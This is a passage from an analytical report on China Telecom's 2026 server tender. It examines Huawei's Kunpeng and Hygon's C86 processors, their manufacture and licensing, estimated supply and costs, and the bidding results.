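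The model spreads assembly among several companies and lets them compete. If Baixin had trouble with its factory, China Telecom could order more from the other four winners, and a partner with its own engineers in a province may repair machines faster than a distant manufacturer could. But all five winners probably depend on Kunpeng processors, so if US sanctions or a production fault held up the chips, they would all run short at about the same time.

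### How far sellers of the same chip compete on price

Partners can undercut each other only on the part of the price they control. On a server that sells for 100 yuan before tax, a partner with xFusion's 2025 gross margin of 8.58% spends 91.42 yuan on parts and assembly. If half of that goes to Huawei and every partner pays Huawei the same, a partner that gets everything else 5% cheaper than its rivals can cut its price by 2.3 yuan. Giving up a third of its gross margin would take off another 2.9 yuan. The two cuts total about 5% of the price, and a much larger cut would leave too little to pay for sales staff and repairs.

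If Huawei's parts make up 70% of the cost, the saving on the other parts falls to 1.4 yuan. A partner that buys more from Huawei is therefore less able to compete on price.

Changjiang's bid, the only one in the June lot that can be estimated, was close to the average, which is consistent with this calculation. But one bid is weak evidence, and the average includes Changjiang's own price. The full list of quotes would be much more informative. If the five winners' prices differed by 15% or 20%, either partners have more freedom than this calculation allows, or they pay Huawei very different prices.

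Huawei could charge its partners different prices, since chip makers often give a server maker a special discount for a large project. In the example above, a 10% discount from Huawei would let one partner cut its price by 4.6 yuan, about twice as much as it could save by buying all the other parts more cheaply. Huawei could thus influence which partner came first in a tender it had not entered. There is no evidence that it did so in June.

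Even on equal terms, competition among the partners holds down their own margins more than it holds down Huawei's price. xFusion's accounts suggest that a determined buyer can sharply reduce a server maker's margins, but the processor maker's margins need not fall too. Intel's customers can switch to AMD and run nearly all the same software. China Telecom had no such alternative in the ARM-A lot, unless Phytium servers were eligible.

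China Telecom has more influence over Huawei's price when it decides the size of the lots. It already has to maintain both Arm and C86 servers, and it can move several thousand machines from Arm to C86 in its next tender if Kunpeng becomes too expensive. Huawei has to consider that when it prices its boards, even if no partner asks for a discount. The threat is weaker for software that China Telecom has already moved to Arm, because it would have to compile and test that software again to move it back.

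## The Kunpeng processor: design, manufacture and measured performance

All five winners of the Arm lot probably depend on Huawei's Kunpeng processors. China Telecom will get its 28,000 Arm servers only if Huawei can supply enough chips, and the servers will be good value only if those chips run the company's software fast enough. Outsiders know much less about Kunpeng than about Intel's and AMD's processors, because Huawei publishes few details and has used the name Kunpeng 920 for at least two different designs.

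### From the Kunpeng 920 to the 960

Huawei's first Arm server chip, the Hi1610, dates from 2013, according to *KBest* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei-affiliated paper about search software for Kunpeng. Huawei launched the Kunpeng 920 on 7 January 2019. AIwire's *Call to ARM* (2019) reported that it had 64 cores, the units that each run a program independently, and a clock speed of 2.6 GHz.

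By August 2025 the latest Kunpeng 920 was a different chip from the 2019 one. Ma and colleagues describe it as having 80 cores, 160 threads and a speed of 2.9 GHz. A thread is a stream of instructions, and a core with two threads can work on one while the other waits for data. The 2019 chip ran one thread per core. WikiChip Fuse's *Huawei Expands Kunpeng Server CPUs, Plans SMT, SVE For Next Gen* reported early on that the next generation would add a second thread per core and SVE, a set of instructions that apply one operation to many numbers at once. The 80-core chip has both, so Huawei seems to have released the planned successor under the old name.

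Huawei was just as discreet about its phone chips in those years. The Kirin 9050 Pro, unveiled in September 2026, was the first new Kirin chip to appear at a flagship launch in six years, according to Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026).

There may also be a Kunpeng 930. In August 2025 an enthusiast who posts as Kurnal took apart a chip of that name. Zuhair reported in *Teardown Reveals Huawei’s Fastest Server Chip, the Kunpeng 930* that it had 120 cores and 16 channels of DDR5 memory (a channel is a separate path between the processor and its memory). But the chip has four pieces of silicon with 40 cores each, or 160 in all. Huawei may have switched off a quarter of them, or the reported total may be wrong.

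At Huawei's annual conference in September 2025, Eric Xu promised the Kunpeng 950 for the first quarter of 2026 and two further models for the first quarter of 2028 (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). The Chinese press calls these two models the Kunpeng 960.

| Chip | Date | Cores / threads | Memory | Process | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunpeng 920, original | January 2019 | up to 64 / 64 | 8 channels, DDR4 | TSMC 7 nm | On sale for years |
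| Kunpeng 920, revised | No public launch; in use by August 2025 | up to 80 / 160 | 8 channels, probably DDR5 | 7 nm | In wide use |
| Kunpeng 930 | Unannounced; teardown August 2025 | 120 reported | 16 channels, DDR5 | TSMC 5 nm reported | Unclear |
| Kunpeng 950 | Promised for first quarter of 2026 | 96 / 192 or 192 / 384 | probably 12 channels, DDR5 | Not public | Perhaps in early systems |
| Kunpeng 960 | Planned for first quarter of 2028 | 96 / 192 or at least 256 / 512 | Not public | Not public | In development |

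The memory entries for the revised 920 and the 950 are inferences from a September 2026 article by IT168 about a new server from Digital China. The article gives the 950 a ratio of 1 to 3.6 between cores and memory access, and 2.25 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor. If the ratio means 3.6 gigabytes per second for each core, the 192-core chip has

192 × 3.6 = 691.2 GB/s,

exactly the bandwidth of twelve channels of DDR5 memory at 7,200 million transfers per second. Dividing by 2.25 gives 307.2 GB/s, exactly eight channels of DDR5 at 4,800 million. Ma and colleagues mention DDR4, but they may have taken that from the specification of the 2019 chip.

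The Digital China server, the R722 K3, belongs to the same series as the machine the company offered China Telecom in 2024. IT168 calls it one of the first complete machines to use the Kunpeng 950. It came out almost three months after China Telecom published the winning candidates, so the partners probably offered the revised 920 in their June bids. The partners might be able to supply the 950 later in the contract period if China Telecom accepts a change of model.

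### Huawei's cores and the Arm licence

Arm sells two main kinds of licence. One lets a chip company use a finished Arm core design in its own chip. The other, an architecture licence, lets the company design its own core as long as it implements the Arm instruction set. Huawei's earlier server chips used Arm's Cortex-A57 and A72 cores. For the Kunpeng 920, Huawei designed its own core, TaiShan v110, under an ARMv8 architecture licence, as eeNews Europe's *New claim for highest-performance ARM-based server processor chip* reported in 2019.

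The licence makes Huawei less dependent on Arm. Huawei said in 2019 that it had a permanent right to use ARMv8, which would let it keep improving its own cores even if Arm never sold it another design. Arm suspended dealings with Huawei after the US added the company to its Entity List in May 2019. That October, Arm concluded that ARMv8 and its successor were of British origin and that it could keep licensing them to Huawei.

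It is not publicly known whether Huawei has licensed that next version, Armv9. IT168's description of the Kunpeng 950 includes SVE2 and CCA, both of which Arm introduced with Armv9. CCA keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory while a program uses it. Either Huawei has the newer licence, or Digital China is using Arm's names for similar features that Huawei designed itself.

### Chiplets, sockets and modest cores

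In July 2025 the hardware site Chips and Cheese published the most detailed outside study of the original Kunpeng 920, *Huawei's Kunpeng 920 and TaiShan v110 CPU Architecture*. The processor consists of several small pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. A compute chiplet has up to 32 cores in groups of four, a shared cache (a small, fast store for recently used data) and the circuits that control the memory. A separate chiplet handles network cards, drives and other devices. The chiplets sit on a thin base of silicon that carries data between them at up to 400 GB/s.

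Huawei's engineers compared the method to Lego. Huawei can build a small processor from one compute chiplet or a 64-core processor from two, so it can cover a range of products without designing each from scratch. Small chiplets also waste less silicon, because a defect ruins less of it.

The drawback is that each compute chiplet has its own memory. A program running on one chiplet waits longer for data stored in the other's memory, so the operating system must try to keep programs close to their data. Chips and Cheese found no evidence that the Kunpeng 920 could combine the memory of its compute chiplets into one uniform pool, as Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors can.

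Servers can also combine several complete processors, each in its own socket on the mainboard. The Kunpeng 920 supports servers with two or four sockets. In a four-socket server, each processor connects directly to the other three through its three external links. WikiChip lists an additional Huawei chip that extends the connection to 32 sockets. AMD's server processors of the same period supported at most two sockets.

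Huawei's supernodes link separate servers. Xu described a first version with up to 16 servers and 48 terabytes of memory. A year later Huawei announced an upgrade for up to 4,096 servers with a shared memory pool of 256 terabytes, according to 中关村在线's *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* (2026). The pool averages 64 gigabytes per server, compared with 3 terabytes in the first version, so most of each server's memory probably stays outside it.

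The original Kunpeng cores are modest in speed, but each chip has many of them. This design suits work that splits into many independent pieces, such as a web server answering thousands of unrelated requests or a cloud provider renting a few cores to each of many customers. It is much less suited to a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Suppose one chip has 64 cores of speed 1 and another has 32 cores of speed 1.5. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel on n cores of speed c, the program's overall speed is

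c ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n).

When the whole program runs in parallel, the 64-core chip is faster, by 64 to 48. But if just 5% of it has to run on one core, the chip with fewer, faster cores is ahead, by 18.8 to 15.4.

Xu's 2028 plan reflects this difference. The 96-core model, with cores at least 50% faster, is for databases and feeding data to AI accelerators. The model with at least 256 cores is for virtual machines, containers (isolated packages of software that share an operating system) and large-scale data analysis. Much of China Telecom's work could run on this second model, particularly the work on servers it divides among cloud customers. Its billing databases would gain more from the faster cores of the 96-core model.

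### From TSMC to SMIC

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, made the original Kunpeng 920 on its 7 nm process. The term "7 nm" refers to a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers generally mean more transistors fit in the same area. TSMC could keep supplying Huawei after the Entity List decision of May 2019 because the list covered only products with a substantial share of US technology.

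In May 2020 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring factories anywhere in the world to get a US licence before using American equipment or software to make chips designed by Huawei. Every advanced factory used such equipment or software, so TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries to the company in mid-September.

The only realistic replacement was SMIC, mainland China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, because the Dutch government does not let their only maker, ASML, export them to China. It uses older machines and prints the most detailed layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce defects. A teardown of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in September 2023 found a processor made with SMIC's 7 nm process, the first public proof that SMIC could make such chips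 for Huawei in quantity.

There is less evidence that SMIC makes Kunpeng processors. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* compares two Kunpeng 920 packages that came from different countries and used different packaging methods but contained the same chiplets. Huawei may have stockpiled TSMC's chiplets before the deadline and later had some packaged in China. It may equally have used two packaging suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons.

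*KScaNN* (2025), another paper on search software for Kunpeng, describes the 80-core version as a 7 nm chip too, but the process alone does not show which factory makes it. The 5 nm process that Zuhair reports for the Kunpeng 930 is harder to explain, because TSMC had only a few months in 2020 to make such chips for Huawei legally. The silicon may have been made in those months, or it may have reached Huawei through another company, as many TSMC-made Ascend chiplets later did. Kurnal may also have misidentified the process.

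SMIC probably makes the revised 920 and the 950, because Huawei could hardly supply tens of thousands of new servers a year until 2027 from a stockpile from 2020. No known teardown confirms this.

Neither company publishes SMIC's yield, the fraction of chips on a wafer that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C had risen to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Both figures are old and concern a much larger chip than any Kunpeng chiplet.

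Huawei does not claim to have solved the problem. Xu told the 2025 conference that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up" at the following year's event. Supply matters as much as the speed of each chip because total computing power depends on both, as the research group Epoch AI points out in its analysis of Huawei's 2026 roadmap.

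### Enough chips for 28,000 servers

The known reports don't say how many processors China Telecom requires in each server. Two is the usual number. The Huawei TaiShan 2280 in ServeTheHome's *A Quick Look at the Huawei HiSilicon Kunpeng 920 Arm Server CPU* has two. So does the general-purpose Kunpeng server in *Computational Performance and Energy Efficiency of ARM based HPC servers* (2024), while the AI training machine in the same study has four. A 2026 purchase of four servers by Beijing's sports bureau, 北京市体育局's *2026购置专用设备（服务器）采购需求*, asks for two 7 nm Arm processors in each. On that assumption, the Arm lot needs

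28,000 × 2 = 56,000 processors.

Ma and colleagues put the yearly capacity of the Kunpeng production lines at hundreds of thousands of processors. If capacity is 300,000, this procurement lot would take about 19% of one year's output, or about 12% a year if the branches spread their orders evenly from July 2026 to the end of 2027.

Huawei's cloud business increased its Kunpeng cores from 9 million to 15 million in a year, according to AAP's *Huawei Cloud*, a company release of September 2025. At 80 cores per chip, the increase equals 75,000 processors. Huawei would then have installed more chips in its own data centres in one year than China Telecom plans to buy over the whole contract, unless Huawei counts threads as cores, which would halve the number.

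The order can also be converted into silicon wafers, the 300 mm discs on which SMIC makes its chips. The number of chiplets that fit on a wafer of diameter d, when each has an area S, is approximately

πd²/4S − πd/√(2S).

The second term allows for incomplete pieces at the edge. The area of the revised 920's compute chiplet is not public. Kurnal's Kunpeng 930 has compute chiplets of 252.3 mm² with 40 cores each, and an 80-core processor could contain two such chiplets. About 238 of these chiplets would fit on a wafer.

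Small chiplets have a higher yield than large ones. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of chiplets of area S without any defects is e^(−DS). A 40% yield on an Ascend chiplet of about 665 mm² implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, 71% of the smaller Kunpeng chiplets would work. The table shows how many wafers would be needed for 56,000 processors at this 71% yield and at two lower ones.

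| Yield | Two compute chiplets per processor | Four compute chiplets per processor |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 670 | 1,330 |
| 40% | 1,180 | 2,350 |
| 20% | 2,350 | 4,710 |

Over 18 months, this is 37 to 262 wafers a month. That excludes the chiplet that handles network cards and drives, which may not need the same production lines because the original 920 used an older process for it.

Huawei's phones need far more wafers than the China Telecom order. Xinhua puts Huawei's share of the Chinese phone market at 22.6% in the second quarter of 2026. If buyers took about 65 million phones that quarter, nearly 15 million were Huawei's. With a 110 mm² processor in each and the same defect density, those phones would use roughly 10,000 wafers a month. The highest estimate for the China Telecom order is less than 3% of that. A 7 nm chiplet may well be larger than the 5 nm one in the calculation, but even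 at twice the area, the order would use fewer than 600 wafers a month in the worst case.

The wafers could instead be used for Ascend accelerators. The 1,180 wafers in the middle row of the table would yield about 19,000 Ascend 910C chips, enough for 49 of Huawei's 384-chip supernodes. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of these supernodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为发布业界首个NPO技术超节点，openEuler成为中国服务器操作系统份额第一* (2026). Making Ascend chips instead of this order's Kunpeng processors would increase that number by about 5%.

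SMIC can therefore almost certainly make enough chips for China Telecom. Packaging, a memory shortage, or a decision by Huawei to serve other customers first could still delay the order. Other carriers buy the same processors, so Kunpeng chips could remain scarce overall even if SMIC can easily make enough for one order.

### Huawei's performance figures

At the 2019 launch, Huawei called the Kunpeng 920 the fastest Arm server processor and said it scored over 930 on SPECint, a widely used test of integer calculations. A score that high fits the 2006 version of the test, which SPEC, the industry body behind it, replaced in 2017. Scores from the two versions cannot be compared directly.

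The claims for the 80-core version are bolder. Ma and colleagues write that it "matches" AMD's EPYC 9654 in computing power. They list core counts and clock speeds for both chips, and multiplying the two gives almost the same result:

80 × 2.9 = 232 for the Kunpeng,

96 × 2.4 = 230.4 for the EPYC.

But this product counts only the clock cycles the cores complete, not how much work a core does in each cycle, which can differ by half or more between designs. The AMD chip also has vector instructions that handle 512 bits at a time, while Kunpeng's standard ones handle 128.

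The same paper reports a test of vector search, in which a computer looks for the stored items most similar to a query, such as pictures that resemble a given picture. The researchers ran their own search program, KBest, on the Kunpeng 920, and three established programs on the EPYC 9654, using four real datasets. KBest on the Kunpeng answered more queries per second.

The result shows that a Kunpeng server with good software can beat an AMD server with common software, which is useful to someone who needs vector search. It is weak evidence about the processors, because the test changed both the program and the chip, and KBest's optimisations more than doubled its speed. A fairer test would tune one program equally well for both machines.

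IT168 repeats Digital China's claims that the Kunpeng 950 delivers a 1.4-fold gain in whole-server performance and 35% more performance on business software after special tuning. The article does not name the tests or the older machine used for comparison. The 35% figure may be closer to what a buyer would notice, though it depends on tuning for each type of work.

### Independent measurements

Few outsiders have tested a Kunpeng processor, partly because Huawei does not sell it on its own. Chips and Cheese tested one that Huawei had built into a network card. The processor had 24 cores and used 32 gigabytes of fairly slow DDR4 memory.

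The site ran SPEC CPU2017 on one core at a time. On the integer tests, the Kunpeng core was 22.5% faster than Arm's Cortex-A72, which Huawei had used before, and 7% faster than Goldmont Plus, which Intel made for cheap, low-power computers. Arm's Neoverse N1, designed with similar goals and also made on TSMC's 7 nm process, was 52.2% faster than the Kunpeng core overall and faster in every individual test. AMD's Zen 2 was faster still.

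The detailed measurements suggest that prediction errors and weaker caches slowed the Kunpeng core. It was worse than Neoverse N1 at predicting which instructions a program would need next, so it more often had to discard work and start again. It also had half as much private cache, and the larger shared cache was slow when several cores used the same data. Neoverse N1 was more than twice as fast in the test with the widest gap. The tester suspected a faulty run in one of the other tests but could not repeat that test for the official score.

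If speed rose in proportion to the number of cores, a 64-core Kunpeng 920 would have about 53% of the speed of an 80-core Ampere Altra, which uses Neoverse N1. The Kunpeng would do 64 units of work and the Altra 80 × 1.522, or about 122. This estimate is rough because real servers rarely scale in exact proportion to their core count, and a full Kunpeng server has faster memory than the network card.

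These results are for the 2019 core. The revised 920 has a second thread per core, newer vector instructions and a higher clock speed, and the core itself may be much better. Zuhair considers the Kunpeng 930 comparable to Intel and AMD products from a few generations ago, based on an assessment of the hardware without a speed test.

Kunpeng servers are likely to be clearly slower per processor than the best American ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because no known independent test compares a recent Kunpeng server with Intel's Xeon 6 or AMD's EPYC 9005 series. The EPYC 9654 in Huawei's comparison dates from 2022, and AMD has sold a 192-core server processor since October 2024. The larger Kunpeng 950 also has 192 cores, but it comes about two years later and probably uses an older manufacturing process.

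China Telecom can make up for slower processors with more servers. If a Kunpeng server did 70% of the work of an Intel one, the carrier would need about 43% more machines for the same job, plus space and electricity for them. Many carrier servers run well below full load for much of the day, and a slower processor may make little difference there.

### The cost of moving software to Arm

China Telecom also has to pay for moving programs from x86 to Arm, mostly once per program, however many servers run it. Suppose an engineer who costs 50,000 yuan a month can rebuild and test a program in six months. The total of 300,000 yuan is about the price of one server in the Arm lot. Spread over 1,000 servers, it adds 300 yuan, or 0.1%, to the cost of each. If the program runs on only one server, it doubles the cost, so a small cloud customer may be better off with a slower processor that runs x86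 programs directly.

Getting a program to run on Kunpeng is often easier than making it fast. The vector search software KBest is a well-documented example. Most vector search software had been written for x86, so KBest's engineers first replaced the x86 vector instructions with Arm ones. The Arm instructions handle fewer numbers at a time, so the engineers compared each query with a batch of stored items to keep the processor busy.

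They also had to bring data into the cache before the program needed it. The search jumps around in memory, which defeats the processor's automatic guesses. KBest therefore requests a batch of B items in advance:

B = αC ÷ (d × s), rounded down.

C is the cache available to a thread, α is the fraction of it set aside for the batch, d is the number of values that describe an item, and s is the size of each value in bytes. With 32 kilobytes of cache, half of it set aside, and 128 values of 4 bytes each, the batch contains 32 items. Too large a batch would push useful data out of the cache, so the right batch size for an Intel processor may be wrong for a Kunpeng.

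Finally, they set the operating system to manage memory in blocks of 2 megabytes instead of 4 kilobytes. For 64 gigabytes of data, this reduces the number of blocks from almost 17 million to about 33,000, so the processor spends less time looking them up. The same change helps on x86. A company that tunes its software during a move to Arm may therefore credit the new processor with gains it could have had on the old one.

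Postal Savings Bank of China carried out one of the largest known moves to Kunpeng. In April 2022 it finished rolling out a new core system for personal accounts, which serves more than 600 million customers. The system runs on Kunpeng servers and uses openGauss, a database that Huawei released as open source. The bank rewrote the software as many small services that run across ordinary servers. The project shows that Kunpeng can handle a large bank's daily transactions, but its cost is a poor estimate of the cost of changing processors alone, because the bank also replaced the software design and the database.

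Later buyers have an easier task because much common software already runs on Kunpeng. Huawei's cloud business counts more than 25,000 adapted applications. Huawei also reports 4.16 million Kunpeng developers and over 20 million installations of openEuler, according to 凤凰网科技. These totals don't show how many programs run well or how many developers are active. Kunpeng also benefits from work others do for Arm. *CodegenBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models write code for different processors, notes that Arm has far more public examples and tuning guides than Sunway, a Chinese design with its own instruction set.

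## The 12,000 C86 servers: Hygon and its licence from AMD

The 12,000 C86 servers run x86 programs without changes, so China Telecom avoids most of the work of moving software to Arm. Their processors almost certainly come from Hygon (海光), a Chinese chip designer that began with a design it licensed from AMD. That licence makes it harder to judge whether these servers replace US chips than whether the Kunpeng servers do.

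China Telecom's notices did not name the processors in this lot either, but C86 is Hygon's product label. On a purchasing list from Zhejiang Gongshang University, servers from Great Wall, Hikvision and Hoodblue all have a "Hygon C86-3G" processor. The other Chinese designer of x86 processors, Zhaoxin, got its technology from VIA of Taiwan and is better known for desktop computers.

### Why a domestic tender includes x86 machines

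If the 12,000 servers run 1,000 different programs, and each would cost 300,000 yuan to move to Arm, moving them all would cost 300 million yuan, about 9% of the winning bids for the lot. The number of programs is a guess, and some could not be moved at all.

Hygon's chips are not fully compatible with x86 software. An x86 program can read the maker's name from the processor, which is "GenuineIntel" on an Intel chip and "HygonGenuine" on a Hygon one. A program that recognises only Intel and AMD may fail to start or may run slower code. Linux developers had to add Hygon's name to the operating system's core in 2018 so that it would treat the chips like related AMD chips. A cloud operator also cannot normally move a running virtual machine from an Intel server to a Hygon one. It has to shut the machine down and restart it on the new server, which takes minutes, whereas a move to Arm can take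 months.

C86 servers made up 8.7% of the 156,000 machines in China Telecom's 2024 tender, or about 13,600. In June 2026 they made up 30% of a much smaller order. Their share more than tripled, but the number fell slightly, to 12,000.

### The 2016 joint ventures

AMD lost $660 million in 2015 and needed money. In February 2016 it formed a joint venture with a Chinese partner, THATIC, now the listed company Hygon Information Technology. The venture consisted of two companies in Chengdu. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List* gives their ownership, and the roles below follow the usual account of the deal.

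| Company | AMD | Chinese partner | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) | 51% | 49% | Held AMD's technology and ordered the chips from a factory |
| Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design | 30% | 70% | Adapted the design and sold the finished processors in China |

The two-company structure was probably a response to AMD's cross-licence with Intel, which lets each use the other's x86 patents. The licence covers subsidiaries but does not let AMD pass Intel's rights to an outsider, so AMD kept a majority of the company that had the chips made. The design company was majority Chinese-owned, so it could present the processors as domestic products.

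AMD's accounts leave some doubt about who controlled the two companies. A parent normally adds all the revenue and costs of a company it controls to its own. According to its annual report for 2019, AMD did not do this for either company, even though it owned most of HMC. AMD had paid for its shares with patents instead of cash, and the Chinese partner had to finance the business. By the end of 2019 AMD valued its investment at zero.

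The licence was worth much more to AMD than the shares. The venture agreed to pay $293 million over several years as it reached technical milestones, plus a royalty on its chips. A development agreement in March 2017 added another royalty. AMD recorded $52 million from the licence in 2017 and $60 million in 2019. It recorded $86 million from the development agreement in 2018. These were large sums for AMD at the time. It lost $33 million in 2017, even with the licence income, and made a net profit of $341 million in 2019.

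In June 2019 the US Commerce Department added THATIC and both joint-venture companies to the Entity List, along with Sugon (中科曙光), a supercomputer maker and Hygon's largest shareholder. American critics accused AMD of handing a strategic technology to China. AMD replied that it had briefed US agencies from 2015 and that none had objected. Shortly before the listing, it had said that the licence covered a single generation of technology and that it would not license newer designs.

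The listing cut Hygon off from further AMD technology, but Hygon kept the designs it already had. Being listed also does not prevent a company from paying an American one.

### Signs that AMD still earns royalties

AMD still reports income under the heading it used for the 2016 licence. edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting* reproduces AMD's figures for this "licensing gain", which were $34 million in 2023, $48 million in 2024 and $67 million in 2025. The payer is not listed in the table, but Hygon is the most likely one.

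Hygon's revenue was about 6.0 billion yuan in 2023 and 9.2 billion in 2024. At each year's average exchange rate, AMD's gain was about 4.0% of that revenue in 2023 and 3.8% in 2024. A royalty at a roughly fixed rate would produce similar percentages, though the gain could also include late milestone payments.

If the rate is 4%, AMD's income from the C86 lot can be estimated in the same way as Huawei's from the Arm lot. Without value-added tax, the 3.3 billion yuan of winning bids comes to about 2.92 billion. If processors account for a fifth of that, an assumption, AMD would receive

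2.92 billion × 0.20 × 0.04 ≈ 23 million yuan,

or about $3.4 million. This is less than 1% of the lot's value.

The trend in Hygon's royalties is better evidence about its technology than the amount is. Royalties appear to have doubled between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that Hygon's newer processors still use something from AMD. Hygon stopped relying on its first chips years ago, so if the newer ones used nothing from AMD, royalties should have shrunk as the old models disappeared.

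### Hygon's chips

Hygon's first server processor, the Dhyana, went on sale in 2018. It was very close to AMD's first-generation EPYC processors, which used the same Zen core. Hygon's most visible change was to add China's own encryption standards, SM2, SM3 and SM4. It later built CSV, a feature that protects a cloud customer's data from other users of the server, on AMD's method of encrypting a virtual machine's memory.

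Hygon says it developed the later generations itself. The table gives the top model of each main generation, with figures from the company or from press reports of its plans. Peak bandwidth is the number of memory channels times the transfer rate times 8 bytes.

| Generation | Date | Cores / threads | Memory | Peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhyana | 2018 | 32 / 64 | 8 channels, DDR4-2666 | 171 GB/s |
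| C86-3G | 2022 | 32 / 64 | 8 channels, DDR4-3200 | 205 GB/s |
| C86-4G | about 2024 | 64 / 128 | 12 channels, DDR5-4800 | 461 GB/s |
| C86-5G | plans public in 2025 | 128 / 512 | 16 channels, DDR5-5600 | 717 GB/s |

The C86-4G is the most likely processor for the June lot, since China Telecom asked for high-performance machines and the C86-5G may have come too late for the bids. It has fewer cores than the revised Kunpeng 920 but, if the Kunpeng has eight channels of DDR5, about 50% more memory bandwidth. The extra bandwidth would help databases and other programs that spend much of their time waiting for data.

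Older C86-3G machines can be very cheap. The Great Wall server on the Zhejiang list costs 19,000 yuan and the Hikvision one 12,500, compared with an average of 275,000 in China Telecom's lot. The university's list gives the number of memory and drive slots but no capacities, so its prices are probably for machines with little or nothing in those slots. Memory, storage and faster processors may therefore account for most of the price of a carrier's server.

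Independent tests of Hygon's chips are almost as scarce as tests of Kunpeng. In 2020 the hardware site AnandTech tested early Hygon processors and found that they performed similarly to AMD's first Zen chips in much ordinary work but were slower in some floating-point calculations. No known independent test compares the C86-4G in a server with a current Intel or AMD machine. AMD sold a 64-core server processor in 2019, about five years before Hygon reached that core count.

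Hygon has no factory of its own and does not disclose which one it uses now. GlobalFoundries, an American company, made AMD's first Zen processors and probably the first Hygon chips too. Hygon could no longer use GlobalFoundries after the US added it to the Entity List. In October 2022 the US also extended its restrictions on Hygon and some other Chinese supercomputing companies to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. SMIC is the most plausible manufacturer today, though no public teardown has confirmed it.

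If SMIC makes both companies' processors, Hygon and Huawei compete for the same production lines. At two processors per server, the C86 lot needs 24,000 chips, compared with 56,000 for the Arm lot. If each Hygon chip took as much silicon as a Kunpeng, the C86 lot would use between 16 and 112 wafers a month over 18 months, too few to strain SMIC's capacity.

### Six bidders and one rejection

Five of the six bidders for the June C86 lot are known. 王 (2026), in *中国电信天翼云采购150台C86服务器*, lists ZTE first, Inspur third and Lenovo fourth, which leaves second place for H3C, the other winner. Zhongke Kekong also bid, and the press has not named the sixth company.

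Lenovo's fourth place explains why Liu included it among the winners. China Telecom probably published a ranking of four companies and gave shares only to the first three, with Lenovo in reserve. This is a better explanation than a mix-up with China Mobile's list from the same day. A reserve among the Arm companies could also explain why Liu counted six of them and 快科技 only five.

Lenovo came third in the C86 lot of China Telecom's 2024 tender, as Huang reported, and first in a separate lot for general-purpose servers. All three C86 winners in 2026 also sell Intel servers, so they probably depend less on Hygon than the Arm winners do on Huawei. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, owned 49% of H3C until 2024, when it sold most of that stake to H3C's Chinese parent.

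Zhongke Kekong was the bidder with the closest ties to Hygon. It is a server maker in Kunshan, near Shanghai, and sells machines with Hygon processors. Sugon has been one of its shareholders and also owned about 28% of Hygon in 2025.

The evaluation committee rejected Zhongke Kekong for failing to meet an essential requirement (实质性响应). Such requirements can apply to the machine, for example a minimum amount of memory, or to paperwork, for example a certificate or signature. 快科技 does not report which requirement the company failed to meet, and no fuller explanation has appeared.

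Such a rejection may reveal little about a server, as a smaller tender later in the year shows. On 28 September 2026 China Telecom's cloud subsidiary, Tianyi Cloud, invited bids for 150 C86 servers. Four companies bid. Inspur came first, and the committee rejected ZTE and Lenovo.

| Company | June lot, 12,000 servers | Tianyi Cloud, 150 servers |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE | First | Rejected over essential requirements and product certification |
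| H3C | Second | Not known to have bid |
| Inspur | Third | First |
| Lenovo | Fourth, apparently without a share | Rejected over the requirements for its price offer |
| Zhongke Kekong | Rejected over essential requirements | Not known to have bid |

ZTE's problem concerned CCC, China's compulsory product certification. A bidder without the certificate could still take part if it promised to obtain one before shipping the servers. 王 points out that the notice did not specify which document or answer fell short. ZTE had ranked first in a 12,000-server lot a few months earlier, and may have won the largest share of it, so its paperwork is more likely to have been at fault than its ability to build the servers. The same may be true of Zhongke Kekong's rejection in June.

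The Tianyi Cloud tender also gives a second price for C86 servers. Inspur bid 61.254 million yuan before tax, which comes to

61,254,000 ÷ 150 = 408,360 yuan

per server. The June average, once value-added tax comes off, was about 243,000, so Tianyi Cloud would pay roughly 68% more. It set ceilings of 450,000 yuan for one model and 330,000 for the other. At least 98 of the 150 machines must be the dearer model, because any smaller number would put Inspur's total above the limits. Different specifications probably account for much of the gap with June. Tianyi Cloud also wanted delivery within 25 days and had only 150 machines to offer, which gave it less bargaining power than the carrier's head office.

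### The failed merger with Sugon

In May 2025 Hygon and Sugon announced a plan to merge. Hygon would have issued new shares to Sugon's shareholders at a ratio set by agreed prices for the two stocks:

79.26 ÷ 143.46 ≈ 0.5525 Hygon shares for each Sugon share.

The plan valued Sugon at about 116 billion yuan. The companies called it off in December 2025, citing the deal's size and a large change in market conditions since they drew it up.

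After a merger, Hygon would have sold complete servers through Sugon while supplying processors to Sugon's rivals, including ZTE, H3C and Inspur. Those companies could have feared that Hygon would charge them more than Sugon or deliver their chips later. Huawei had tried to get out of the same position when it offered to stop selling TaiShan servers. Without the merger, Hygon's conflict of interest is weaker, but it remains as long as Sugon is a large shareholder.

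### Whether a Hygon server replaces US technology

China Telecom treats the C86 machines as domestic, and Hygon's processors appear on the official lists of approved chips. This is reasonable in terms of supply. A Chinese company designs and sells the processors, and AMD cannot stop deliveries because it does not make the chips. By contrast, Montage, a Shanghai company, has sold an x86 line called Jintide that combines Intel's silicon with Chinese security features, so supplies would run out if Intel stopped shipping.

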